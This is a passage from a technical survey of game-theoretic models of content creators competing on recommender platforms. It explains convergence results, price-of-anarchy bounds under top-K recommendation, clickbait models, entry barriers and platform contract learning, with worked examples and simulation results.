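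In their example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of users. Creator 1's quality on these topics is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and creator 2's is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If the reward is exposure, creator 2 chooses the first topic and creator 1 the second. If the reward is clicks, creator 1 prefers the third topic to the second, because its higher quality there makes up for the smaller audience ($0.2\times0.8=0.16$ against $0.3\times0.4=0.12$).

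Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that every sequence of better responses ends, under either kind of pay. For exposure, the argument starts by supposing that the creators go round in a cycle:

1. The best quality on the most popular topic can't fall during the cycle. It would fall only if the sole best creator left, and that creator already has the largest audience available. Since a cycle returns to its starting point, the best quality can't rise either. The same reasoning then works down the list of topics.
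2. Creators can therefore only join or leave ties for first place. Let $W_k$ be the smallest number of creators tied for first on topic $k$ at any point in the cycle, and $D(k)$ the topic's audience. A creator who joins topic $k$ earns at most $D(k)/(W_k+1)$.
3. At some point the number tied on topic $k$ falls back to $W_k$. The creator who leaves was earning exactly $D(k)/(W_k+1)$ and must be moving to a topic $k'$ that pays more, so $D(k')/(W_{k'}+1)$ is larger than $D(k)/(W_k+1)$.
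4. Repeating step 3 produces an endless list of topics with ever larger values. There are only finitely many topics, so this is impossible.

Creators may still take a long time to settle, and Ben-Porat and colleagues left open how long this takes in general. A bound is known for the case where there are as many creators as topics, all qualities differ and no two audiences are the same size. If creators in that case take turns choosing their best response for exposure, the number of switches before they settle is at most proportional to the square of the number of creators.

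### How sharing an audience can keep creators moving

The guarantee fails if the platform shares each topic's audience in proportion to a score based on quality. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that creators who want exposure can end up in cycles whenever the score is continuous in quality and more than twice as high at quality 1 as at quality 0. The softmax rule used in exposure games meets these conditions, at least in its standard form.

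Their proof uses four creators and three topics. In a version with round numbers, 52% of users want sports, 25% want travel and 23% want cooking, and the score equals quality. Creator A has quality 1 in sports. Creator B has quality 1 in sports and 0.6 in travel. Creator C has 0.6 in sports and 0.1 in cooking. Creator D has 0.1 in travel and 0.6 in cooking. All other qualities are zero. At the start, A, B and C post sports and D posts travel.

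| Who switches | From | To | Audience before | Audience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | sports | travel | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| C | sports | cooking | 19.5% | 23.0% |
| D | travel | cooking | 3.6% | 19.7% |
| B | travel | sports | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| C | cooking | sports | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| D | cooking | travel | 23.0% | 25.0% |

After six profitable switches, the creators are back where they started. Yet this game has two pure equilibria. If C had switched to cooking first, its audience would have risen from 12% to 23% and no creator would have wanted to switch again. If the next creator to move is chosen at random each time, the creators will eventually reach an equilibrium, but some orders of play never reach either one.

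Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PPA-Game*, study this way of sharing an audience with creators who know neither the demand for each topic nor their own strength in it. PPA stands for proportional payoff allocation. If $\mu_k$ is the total attention available for topic $k$ and $w_{j,k}$ is creator $j$'s strength in it, a creator who picks that topic earns

$$\mu_k\,\frac{w_{j,k}}{\sum_{j'\text{ on }k}w_{j',k}}$$

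A pure equilibrium doesn't always exist, but when Xu and colleagues generated 20 million random games with 10 to 100 creators and as many topics, all but one game had such an equilibrium. They also proved that one always exists in several special cases, for instance if each creator is equally strong in every topic, or if all topics attract the same attention. But the existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that creators will settle, as the four-creator cycle shows.

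Xu and colleagues therefore designed a learning method for the creators, who choose topics simultaneously over many rounds. Each creator's regret grows no faster than $\log^{1+\eta}T$, for any $\eta>0$. That is much slower than the $\sqrt T$ growth of Exp3's bound, but Exp3's bound holds for any sequence of payoffs. The new bound assumes that demand is fixed and that all creators use a method built for this game. The result shows that creators could learn well from their own earnings, but not whether real creators do anything similar.

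### Concave scores and average content

Madmon and colleagues let creators adjust their content continuously. Creator $i$ starts from an original document $s_i^0$ and publishes $s_i$, which can be anywhere in the embedding space. The payoff is exposure minus a penalty for straying from the original:

$$u_i(s)=\mathbb E_x\big[r_i(s;x)\big]-\lambda_i\,d(s_i,s_i^0),\qquad r_i(s;x)=\frac{g(d(s_i,x))}{\sum_j g(d(s_j,x))}$$

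Here $x$ is what a user is looking for, $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much the creator minds changing the document. The platform chooses the activation function $g$, which turns distance into a positive score that is higher for closer documents.

If $g$ is concave, each step closer raises the score by less than the one before. With $g(t)=\sqrt{1-t}$, for example, moving from distance 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.13 to the score, while moving from 0.2 to 0.1 adds only 0.05. The softmax function $g(t)=e^{-5t}$ has the opposite effect, adding 0.007 for the first move and 0.24 for the second. Softmax therefore rewards a creator most for the last bit of relevance, which encourages creators to compete for first place.

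Madmon and colleagues proved that $g$ is concave exactly when every game with this ranking rule is socially concave. A game is socially concave if it meets two conditions:

- Some weighted sum of all payoffs is concave in everyone's content taken together. This is automatic here. Exposure always adds up to 1, so the plain sum is 1 minus the penalties, and the distances are convex.
- Each creator's payoff is convex in the rivals' content. This is where $g$ comes in. If $g$ is concave, the rivals' total score $G$ is concave in their content. Creator $i$'s share, $g_i/(g_i+G)$, falls as $G$ rises, but at a slowing rate, which makes it convex.

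In 2009 Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav had shown what no-regret learning achieves in such games. Let $\hat s$ be the list of the creators' average content over $T$ rounds, $\bar u_i$ creator $i$'s average payoff, and $R_i(T)$ the creator's regret. By the second condition, no content can earn creator $i$ more than $\bar u_i+R_i(T)/T$ if the rivals post their averages. By the first, the total payoff at $\hat s$ is at least the sum of the $\bar u_j$. No rival gets more than $\bar u_j+R_j(T)/T$ of it, so creator $i$ gets at least $\bar u_i$ minus the rivals' average regrets. The most that any creator could gain by leaving $\hat s$ is therefore

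$$\frac1T\sum_j R_j(T)$$

If three creators each have a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, their average regrets per round sum to 0.03. As average regret goes to zero, the strategy profile $\hat s$ approaches a Nash equilibrium. In games without this structure, no-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

The guarantee covers creators' average content, but what they actually post may keep changing. A creator who alternates between pure sports and pure travel videos has an average halfway between the two, even though they have never made a video like that. Madmon and colleagues suggest that creators could learn for a while and then permanently switch to posting their average content, which works if they all stop learning at about the same time. The actual content also settled in every run of their simulations, but they have no proof that it must.

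The simulated creators also knew more than real ones do. After each round they learned how a small move in any direction would change their payoff, whereas a bandit learner sees only the payoff it received. The theorem holds only if users' tastes stay fixed, because the equilibrium moves when they change.

A concave $g$ is enough for convergence, but Madmon and colleagues didn't show that creators fail to settle without one. Among concave functions, those that spread exposure more evenly give creators less to gain from relevance, so creators stay closer to their original documents. In the simulations, spreading exposure more evenly was better for creators and worse for users, and it slowed convergence.

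### Publishers competing for AI citations

When an AI system answers a question and cites its sources, publishers compete to be cited. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* keeps the penalty for straying from an original document but changes what publishers aim at. The system builds its answer partly from their documents:

$$y=\alpha\cdot(\text{average of the } k \text{ documents closest to the question})+(1-\alpha)\,z$$

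Here $z$ is the system's answer without the documents, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the documents get. The closer a document is to the final answer $y$, the more credit its publisher receives. A publisher who edits a document may therefore change $y$, and with it the credit every other publisher receives.

If the closest document gets all the credit, there may be no pure equilibrium. Softmax credit can also lead to an endless series of profitable edits when it strongly favours the closest documents. The study proves convergence for a linear rule, which gives each of $n$ publishers $1/n$ of the credit, plus $m$ times the amount by which the document is closer to the answer than its rivals are on average. The proof requires the system to use every publisher's document ($k=n$). The game then has the potential

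$$\Psi=-(1-\alpha)m\sum_i d(s_i,z)-\frac{\alpha m(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(s_i,s_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,d(s_i,s_i^0)$$

Publishers raise it by moving their documents towards the system's own answer, towards each other's documents or back towards their originals. With three or more publishers and $\alpha>0$, the middle term increases as the publishers' documents become more similar.

If the system uses only some of the documents ($k<n$), the linear rule no longer guarantees a potential, and better responses can go on forever. This is a serious limitation because systems that search the web usually retrieve only a few of very many documents.

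In simulations with five publishers and $k=n$, the linear rule and a mild softmax always led to an equilibrium, while giving all the credit to the closest document almost never did. That instability is a drawback for publishers who don't want to keep rewriting, but the rule usually gave users more relevant answers and citations. When the answer came entirely from publishers' documents, however, the rule made the answers less relevant.

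### Paying for what users gain

In the sports and travel game, creators settled on an outcome that left travel fans with nothing. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to a natural-looking property of creators' pay. Most platforms pay more for more relevant content. Their total pay to all creators also tends to rise when any one creator's content becomes more relevant, because total engagement rises. The paper calls pay with this second property monotone.

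In one example, there are $n$ creators and $2n$ users. One trend interests $n+1$ users, and each of the other $n-1$ users has a separate niche interest. Content costs nothing to make, and each creator serves one interest. A creator who is alone in serving a user earns 1 from that user. Under monotone pay, the total paid for a trend user can't fall below 1 as more creators join the trend. So even if all $n$ creators follow it, each earns at least $(n+1)/n$, which is more than the 1 available from a niche. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to follow the trend.

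If users care only about the best item they see, welfare is then $n+1$ out of a possible $2n$, which is about half when there are many creators. If users pay attention to the top $K$ items, welfare is at most about $K/(K+1)$ of the best possible, so the loss shrinks as $K$ grows. In another paper, Yao and colleagues proved an upper bound on users' losses for no-regret creators under top-$K$ recommendation, and that bound also shrinks as $K$ grows.

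Their solution lets total pay fall when too many creators serve the same users. It divides satisfaction into the same slices as the Shapley mediator, and each item covers the slices up to its relevance. If $k$ creators cover a slice, each earns $f_k$ times the slice's width, where $f_1\ge f_2\ge\dots\ge0$. In the general version, $f_k$ can vary along the scale. Yao and colleagues call this a backward rewarding mechanism because a creator's pay depends on the scores of lower-ranked rivals but not higher-ranked ones. The Shapley mediator is the case $f_k=1/k$.

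Every rule of this kind has a potential. A slice covered by $k$ creators adds $f_1+\dots+f_k$ times its width. Let $\sigma_{(k)}$ be the relevance of the user's $k$-th best item. At least $k$ creators cover the scale up to $\sigma_{(k)}$, so the potential for one user is

$$\sum_k f_k\,\sigma_{(k)}$$

before subtracting creators' costs. Now let $r_k$ be the attention a user gives to the item in place $k$, so that the user's welfare is $\sum_k r_k\sigma_{(k)}$. If the platform sets $f_k=r_k$, the potential and welfare are the same thing. Every profitable switch then raises welfare by exactly what the creator gains.

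When users look only at the best item, this rule rewards that item's creator for its lead over the runner-up and gives the other creators nothing. Two equally good sports creators therefore earn nothing from sports fans. If one of them switches to travel, that creator earns 0.30, the other earns 0.70, and welfare reaches 1.00.

Creators can still get stuck in a worse outcome. Suppose half of users want sports and half want travel. Creator A has quality 1 in sports and 0.6 in travel, and creator B has the reverse. If A posts travel and B posts sports, each earns 0.30. Either would earn only 0.20 by switching to their stronger topic, because the other creator already covers it with quality 0.6. Welfare stays at 0.6, although it would be 1 if they swapped topics. Yao and colleagues proved that the best outcome is always an equilibrium and that, in the trend and niche game, every equilibrium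 is optimal. They did not prove that creators always reach the best equilibrium.

The rule also requires the platform to know how relevant each item is and how users divide their attention. If the platform doesn't know how users divide their attention, Yao and colleagues propose finding good values of $f_k$ by simulation. The simulator picks a creator at random, shifts that creator's content slightly in a random direction and keeps the change if the creator earns at least as much. The platform then keeps a change in $f_k$ if welfare rises. In their experiments with synthetic users and MovieLens data, backward rewards produced higher welfare than monotone ones.

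### Newcomers

Convergence results usually assume a fixed set of creators. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) ask whether a new creator could profitably join established ones. In their model, creators choose the quality of their content, higher quality costs more, and the platform divides a limited pot of money by rank.

Suppose the best item earns 1, the others earn nothing, and quality $q$ costs $2q$. Two established creators are in equilibrium when each picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.5. An item of quality $q$ then beats the rival's with probability $2q$, so both creators break even. A newcomer has to beat two rivals, which happens with probability $4q^2$. At quality 0.25, the newcomer expects to earn 0.25 and pays 0.50. It breaks even only at 0 and 0.5, so a newcomer who tries qualities in between loses money while learning.

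The same holds for many rank-based rewards if the newcomer has the same costs as everyone else, perfect quality costs more than the total reward, and the total reward doesn't grow. If rewards are instead proportional to quality, a newcomer can profit as long as the first small amount of quality has a low enough cost. When the established creators' qualities add up to 2, that cost must be less than 0.5 per unit of quality.

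Such barriers aren't necessarily bad for users. If newcomers could keep joining and splitting the same rewards, each creator would have less and less to spend on quality. Zhu and colleagues proved that a platform can raise quality by charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the rewards.

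## 2023: how well users fare when creators learn

Creators who keep adjusting their content may never reach an equilibrium, so a guarantee about users' welfare is more useful if it doesn't depend on one. Yao and colleagues proved such a guarantee in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* If the platform pays creators for engagement and they learn with low regret, users lose at most about half of the best possible welfare to competition. The loss is smaller when the platform shows longer lists and users' choices are partly unpredictable.

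### Choosing from a list

The platform shows each user the $K$ most relevant of $n$ creators' items, and she picks one. An item's value to her is again its relevance $\sigma$ plus a random term for her mood. The random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer right tail. Their mean is zero, and $\beta$ sets their spread. A user choosing between a perfect match and an irrelevant item almost always takes the match at $\beta=0.1$, but takes the irrelevant item about 12% of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

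The Gumbel distribution leads to simple formulas. If $\mathcal T_j$ is the list that user $j$ sees, her expected utility is

$$\pi_j(s)=\beta\ln\sum_{k\in\mathcal T_j}e^{\sigma(s_k,x_j)/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a user gets 0.16 from five irrelevant items, because she can pick whichever happens to suit her mood. She gets 1.00 from one perfect match and four irrelevant items, and 1.16 from five perfect matches. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first perfect match.

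Creators earn the value that users get from their items. One might expect a user to get less, on average, from the less relevant items she picks. But she picks such an item only when its random term is unusually high, and with Gumbel noise the two effects cancel exactly. Whatever she picks is worth $\pi_j$ on average, so a creator's pay from her is $\pi_j$ times the chance that she picks the creator's item:

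$$u_i(s)=\sum_{j:\,i\in\mathcal T_j}\pi_j(s)\,\frac{e^{\sigma(s_i,x_j)/\beta}}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal T_j}e^{\sigma(s_k,x_j)/\beta}}$$

Total welfare is $W(s)=\sum_j\pi_j(s)$, which is also the creators' total pay.

### The bound

Yao and colleagues proved that in every such game the price of anarchy over all coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) satisfies

$$\text{PoA}\le1+\frac{1}{c(\beta,K)},\qquad c(\beta,K)=\frac{(b+1)\ln(b+K)}{(b+K)\,[\ln(b+K)-\ln K]},\qquad b=e^{1/\beta}-1$$

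For $\beta=0.1$ and $K=5$, $b$ is about 22,025 and $c$ is about 1.19. The bound is then 1.84, so users get at least 54% of the best possible welfare. If the platform shows only one item, $c=1$ and the bound is 2 for any $\beta$. The bound also approaches 2 as $\beta$ goes to zero, because users then always take the most relevant item, so the rest of the list makes no difference.

Lengthening the list lowers the bound slowly. While $K$ is much smaller than $e^{1/\beta}$, the bound is close to $2-\beta\ln K$, so at $\beta=0.1$ a list of 100 items lowers it only to 1.54. When $K$ is much larger than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln K$.

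More randomness improves the bound faster, to 1.52 at $\beta=0.5$ and $K=5$. Part of this improvement has little to do with creators. The model assumes that people enjoy something on any list, which brings the ratio of best to worst welfare closer to 1. At this noise level, a list of five irrelevant items already gives a user a welfare of 0.80, compared with 1.22 when one of the five is a perfect match.

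### Why competition can't cost more

The proof rests on two facts about creators' contributions. The first is diminishing returns: an extra creator raises welfare by less when more creators are already there. Functions with this property are called submodular. The second concerns pay. Let $W(s_{-i})$ be welfare without creator $i$. Then

$$u_i(s)\ge c\,[W(s)-W(s_{-i})]$$

Since $c$ is at least 1, creators always earn at least as much as they add. To see where $c$ comes from, take one user and let $v=e^{\sigma/\beta}$ for creator $i$'s item. Let $z$ be the sum of the same quantity over the other $K-1$ items on her list. If creator $i$ left, another item would move onto the list and contribute at least $e^0=1$. The user would therefore lose at most $\beta\ln(v+z)-\beta\ln(1+z)$, whereas the creator earns $\beta\ln(v+z)\cdot v/(v+z)$ from her. The ratio of the creator's earnings to this maximum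 loss is smallest, and equals $c$, when creator $i$'s item is a perfect match and all the others are irrelevant, so that $v=b+1$ and $z=K-1$. In the example with five items, this creator raises the user's utility from 0.16 to 1.00 and earns 1.00, so the ratio is $1.00/0.84\approx1.19$.

Now let $s^*$ be the best possible set of choices and $s$ whatever the creators are doing. Suppose one creator at a time tried their part of $s^*$ while everyone else carried on as before. Adding up what each would earn gives

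$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ \ge\ c\sum_i\big[W(s_i^*,s_{-i})-W(s_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ c\,[W(s^*)-W(s)]$$

The first step uses the inequality about pay. The second adds the items $s_1^*,s_2^*,\dots$ one at a time to everything already on the platform. Because of diminishing returns, each $s_i^*$ adds no more than it would have added to $s_{-i}$ alone. Once all the items are added, users can choose from both $s^*$ and $s$, which is at least as good as having only $s^*$.

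Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if

$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ge\lambda W(s^*)-\mu W(s)$$

for every $s$ and $s^*$. The price of anarchy of such a game is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$. Here both parameters equal $c$, which gives $1+1/c$. (The main text of Yao and colleagues' paper prints both as $1/c$. That would give only the weaker bound $1+c$, and the proof in their appendix uses $c$.)

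In a CCE, no creator gains by committing to $s_i^*$, so

$$\mathbb E[W(s)]=\sum_i\mathbb E[u_i(s)]\ge\sum_i\mathbb E[u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})]\ge c\,\big[W(s^*)-\mathbb E[W(s)]\big]$$

and rearranging gives the theorem. The factor of 2 for a single item is familiar from other markets. Roughgarden shows that it also holds for a class of games that includes firms competing over where to build facilities.

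### Creators who never settle

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to compare each creator's earnings with what $s_i^*$ would have earned. A creator with low regret satisfies the same comparison with a small error. Every other step holds for each round separately, so it also holds for the average over all rounds, even if the creators go round in circles forever. If $R(T)$ is the largest regret of any creator after $T$ rounds, then

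$$\frac{W(s^*)}{\text{average welfare over }T\text{ rounds}}\le1+\frac1c\left(1+\frac{n}{\beta\ln K}\cdot\frac{R(T)}{T}\right)$$

The term $\beta\ln K$ is the utility a user gets from $K$ irrelevant items. Because $\ln K$ is zero at $K=1$, the formula works only if the platform shows at least two items.

The extra term eventually vanishes, but it can matter for a long time. With ten creators, $\beta=0.1$, $K=5$, and pay and welfare counted per user, the bound is 1.89 if each creator's average regret is 0.001 and 2.36 if it is 0.01. Ignoring constants, Exp3's bound on average regret for a creator with ten kinds of content falls to 0.001 only after about 23 million rounds. No real creator posts that many times, so the formula supports optimism about real platforms only if creators learn much faster than in the worst case.

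Every creator must also have low regret. For some other games, Blum and colleagues proved welfare guarantees that hold even when some players behave arbitrarily.

### Games that come close to the bound

For one-item lists, a factor of 2 is the best possible guarantee. To see this, take the trend and niche game with $n$ trend users instead of $n+1$. If all $n$ creators follow the trend, each gets 1, the same as it would get from a niche, so none gains by switching. Welfare is then $n$, while the maximum is $2n-1$, and the ratio of maximum to actual welfare approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

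Yao and colleagues extend this game to longer lists by making each niche slightly larger. They proved that for any $\beta\le1$ and $n>2$, there is a game with

$$\text{PoA}>\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{1}{1+5\beta\ln K}$$

as long as $K$ is at most $n-1$ and at most $e^{1/(5\beta)}$. They describe the upper bound as tight up to negligible constants, but the gap isn't always negligible. At $\beta=0.1$ and $K=5$, the price of anarchy in their game approaches about 1.60 as the number of creators grows, compared with the upper bound of 1.84.

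Yao and colleagues also use the theorem to defend top-$K$ recommendation. Since no policy can exceed the best possible welfare, the bound limits how much better users could do under any other way of choosing $K$ items. This possible improvement is a tiny fraction of the optimum, as they describe it, only for very long lists. At $\beta=0.1$ and $K=5$, the theorem allows an improvement of up to 46% of the best possible welfare.

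### Paying for exposure instead

The guarantee fails if creators earn from exposure. Yao and colleagues imagine one group of users that will accept almost anything but never likes it much, and another that wants a particular kind of high-quality content that few creators can make. When pay depends on exposure, even those few may prefer to make mediocre content that reaches both groups.

In the proof, each group has one user. Creator 1 can make a specialised item, with relevance 1 for the first user and 0 for the second, or a broad item with relevance $\delta$ for both. Everyone else's content is irrelevant to both users. With one-item lists, this is much like Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's example of a platform that always shows the best item. Creator 1 makes the broad item to reach both users, and the loss grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. At $\delta=0.01$, a reward based on engagement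 would give creator 1 0.02 for the broad item and 1 for the specialised one.

The problem persists with longer lists if users' choices aren't too random. With five creators, five-item lists, $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.18$, if creator 1 makes the broad item, each user picks it about 60% of the time, for a total exposure of 1.204. If creator 1 makes the specialised item, the first user nearly always picks it and the second picks it a fifth of the time, for a total of 1.200. Creator 1 therefore still makes the broad item, and welfare is about 0.46 when it could have been 1.16. The price of anarchy is at least 2.5, compared with at most 1.84 under engagement pay.

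Platforms use both kinds of reward. According to Yao and colleagues, they more often reward established creators for engagement and new creators for exposure.

### Simulations

In the first simulations, half of all users belong to one large group and the rest to smaller groups of random sizes. Each creator picks a group to serve, and an item has relevance 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. For games with five creators, Yao and colleagues computed the worst CCE exactly. The highest price of anarchy in ten randomly generated games was always well below the bound, except at $K=1$, where the two were closer:

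| Items shown | Bound, $\beta=0.1$ | Highest found | Bound, $\beta=0.5$ | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.02 |

For larger games, they let the creators learn with Exp3 for 5,000 rounds and averaged welfare over the whole run. With 5 to 40 creators, $\beta=0.1$ and five items shown, the best welfare they could find was at most 1.36 times that average. The true ratios may be higher, because in large games they could only approximate the best outcome.

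A second set of simulations added a safe option, a popular item that every user likes a little. Welfare was higher under engagement pay than under exposure pay throughout. With two-item lists and more than ten creators, the best welfare could be over twice the average under exposure pay. The difference between the two kinds of pay was larger when the safe item was worse, and smaller when lists were longer or choices were more random.

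The most realistic test used ratings from MovieLens-1m, with 6,040 users and 3,883 films. Each simulated creator could "make" any of 500 randomly chosen films, and a film counted as relevant if the user's predicted rating was at least 4 out of 5. The creators ran Exp3 for 1,000 rounds, choosing a film completely at random in a set share of rounds. The table gives the best welfare divided by average welfare, for $\beta=0.1$ and five-item lists:

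| Creators | 0.3% random | 10% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

With five creators, moderate exploration clearly helps, which fits the prediction that users do better when creators have less regret. With 100 creators, learning hardly matters, because even creators who nearly always choose at random supply enough good films to fill each user's list of five. The theorem can't explain these good results either, because with 500 options Exp3's regret bound is still too loose to be useful after 1,000 rounds.

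Creators also made more drama, the most popular genre, than was best for users. The mix of genres was more varied when there were more creators or when creators explored more.

### What the guarantee assumes

For their theorem, Yao and colleagues assume that the platform knows how relevant every item is and that users' tastes stay fixed. If the platform misjudges relevance, creators have a reason to match its mistakes. In one game in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, creators copy the platform's estimate of a user's tastes in every equilibrium, so the user gets content that suits the estimate.

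The formulas depend on Gumbel noise and on each user picking exactly one item. Yao and colleagues have preliminary simulations suggesting that the price of anarchy stays below 2 under other assumptions about choice, but no proof. Even if all the assumptions hold, engagement pay can't remove the loss entirely, because it is a monotone kind of pay. Yao and colleagues showed in their follow-up on incentives that such pay draws too many creators to the largest audience.

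The most doubtful assumption is that engagement equals value to the user. The proof requires creators' total reward to equal users' total welfare, and Yao and colleagues leave the case where they differ as an open question. The assumption remains in later models such as *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), which uses engagement as a stand-in for user welfare.

Some evidence supports it. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* describes experiments in which people whose feeds were ranked by predicted engagement spent more time on the platform and were more likely to keep using it than people with chronological feeds. But it also describes the most engaging content on many platforms as often low in quality, with plenty of clickbait, spam and scams, so people may return to a feed without liking what they see.

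### Clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate engagement from value. Each creator chooses a level of quality $q$ and a level of gaming tricks $g$, such as misleading headlines or deliberately offensive wording. In their running example,

$$\text{engagement}=q+g,\qquad\text{user's benefit}=q-\frac gt+\alpha,\qquad\text{cost}=q+\gamma g$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, $\alpha$ is her benefit from content made with no effort, and $\gamma<1$ is the cost of tricks relative to the cost of quality. She leaves if her benefit would be negative. The platform shows her the most engaging item among those she would accept, and that item's creator earns 1.

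Suppose there are two creators, tricks take no effort ($\gamma=0$), and all users have $t=1$ and $\alpha=1$. Creators add tricks until users are just willing to stay, so $g=q+1$. They still compete on quality, because higher quality lets them use more tricks without losing the user. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. They choose quality the same way if the platform ranks by quality, but then they have no reason to use tricks. If the platform chooses at random, creators make no effort.

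| Platform ranks by | Average quality seen | Average engagement | User's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Ranking by engagement leaves users with nothing, but it produces by far the most engagement, so it would score highest of the three on a welfare measure based on engagement. Immorlica and colleagues proved that whenever users are alike and $\alpha$ is positive, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations, whether or not tricks are free.

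Creators in this model earn from exposure, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when they are paid for engagement. But paying for engagement wouldn't help in the example, because free tricks would raise both a creator's rank and pay, and creators would still use as many as users tolerate. The model may even understate the harm, since its users can judge an item before they consume it, while real clickbait often works because users can't.

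Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 in the example makes tricks take more effort, but it also lowers the average quality that users see from 0.67 to about 0.52, because creators then spend part of their effort on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing how they rank content, which would make gaming easier. Users wouldn't benefit in this example, though, because extra tricks would offset nearly all the extra quality. Their average benefit is close to zero at both values of $\gamma$.

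The model also predicts that content with more tricks tends to have higher quality, since a creator who uses many tricks has to offer enough quality to keep users from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 people assessed tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds it was practically zero. Likes are a poor measure of quality here, because they are a form of engagement and anger may attract them directly.

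Results are less one-sided when users differ in how many tricks they tolerate. In some examples with two types of user, engagement ranking can be better for users than random recommendations when the two types have fairly similar tolerance, but worse when their tolerance is far apart.

Ranking by engagement can also reduce engagement when there are many types of user with clearly different tolerances for tricks. Content with enough tricks to win one type drives away less tolerant users, while rivals with more tricks win the more tolerant ones. Each creator then has a realistic chance of winning only a small part of the audience, and so has little incentive to improve quality. Immorlica and colleagues constructed a case in which ranking by quality produces more total engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform funded by advertising might therefore gain from ranking by quality, even if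 it could measure quality only roughly by surveying some users about what they had seen.

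## The platform as a player that pays, learns and leads

The models so far fix the platform's rule for ranking and pay, but a real platform changes its rule as it sees the results. It has to learn how creators respond while creators are still learning what it rewards. Zhu and colleagues began with the simplest version of this problem, in which only the platform learns.

### Two ways to pay

They compare return-based contracts, which give a creator a share $\alpha$ of the reward their item earns, with feature-based contracts, which pay for the qualities of the item itself, regardless of what it earns.

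Suppose a creator can make a cheap video, which earns 0.40 and costs nothing, or a good one, which earns 1.00 and costs 0.30, and makes the good one when both are equally profitable for the creator. Under a return-based contract, the creator receives a share $\alpha$ of the earnings and makes the good video only if $\alpha-0.30\ge0.40\alpha$. The share must therefore be at least 0.50, which leaves the platform with at most 0.50. A feature-based contract can pay 0.30 for the good video and nothing for the cheap one, which leaves the platform with 0.70.

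Zhu and colleagues proved that the best feature-based contract is at least as good as the best return-based one if the platform shows every item to every user and can choose feature-based contracts that pay a fixed share of an item's expected reward. The second condition is needed because those contracts give creators the same incentives as a return-based contract.

### Searching for the best contract

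The platform doesn't know in advance what creators will make under each contract or how users will like it. For return-based contracts, Zhu and colleagues propose this method:

1. Divide the possible shares into steps of $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$. With 1,000 rounds, the platform considers shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. Offer each share once and record what every creator makes.
3. For every combination of share, creator and user, keep an optimistic estimate of the reward. This is the average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate.
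4. In each later round, choose the share and the recommendations with the highest estimated profit, then update the estimates.

Steps 3 and 4 are an upper confidence bound (UCB) method. The bonus makes the platform try options it knows little about, and the platform then drops those that turn out to be poor.

The platform's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best contract and recommendations from the start. The grid can miss the best share by up to $\varepsilon$, which adds regret proportional to $\varepsilon T$ if a small change in the share has only a small effect on users' rewards. Learning which of the $1/\varepsilon$ shares is best adds about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$, and no method achieves a better growth rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

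A feature-based contract has more details to get right. Zhu and colleagues describe a family of contracts by its intrinsic dimension $d$, which means that the platform needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ contracts to come within $\varepsilon$ of every member. The same approach then has regret of order

$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds with a return-based contract, but only after 10 million with a feature-based contract of dimension 5. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that a platform with little data might start by sharing revenue and later switch to paying for features. They leave open how best to combine the two.

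### Creators as a fixed function

The method depends heavily on step 2. Because creators' content is a fixed function of the contract, the platform needs to offer a contract only once to learn what everyone will make under it. Zhu and colleagues chose this assumption because competition makes creators' best responses awkward to model. A creator's earnings depend on which items the platform recommends, and those recommendations depend on what rivals have made, so the contract alone doesn't determine the creator's best response.

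The assumption also makes the platform's regret a stronger measure than usual. Because creators always respond to a given contract in the same way, the comparison with the best contract includes how they would have responded to that contract. This is a simple case of policy regret.

The method fails when creators are still learning. A creator might post travel videos the first time the platform offers a share of 0.3 and sports videos the next time. The average in step 3 would then mix rewards for different content, and the platform could not tell whether the contract or the creator's experience had caused the change.

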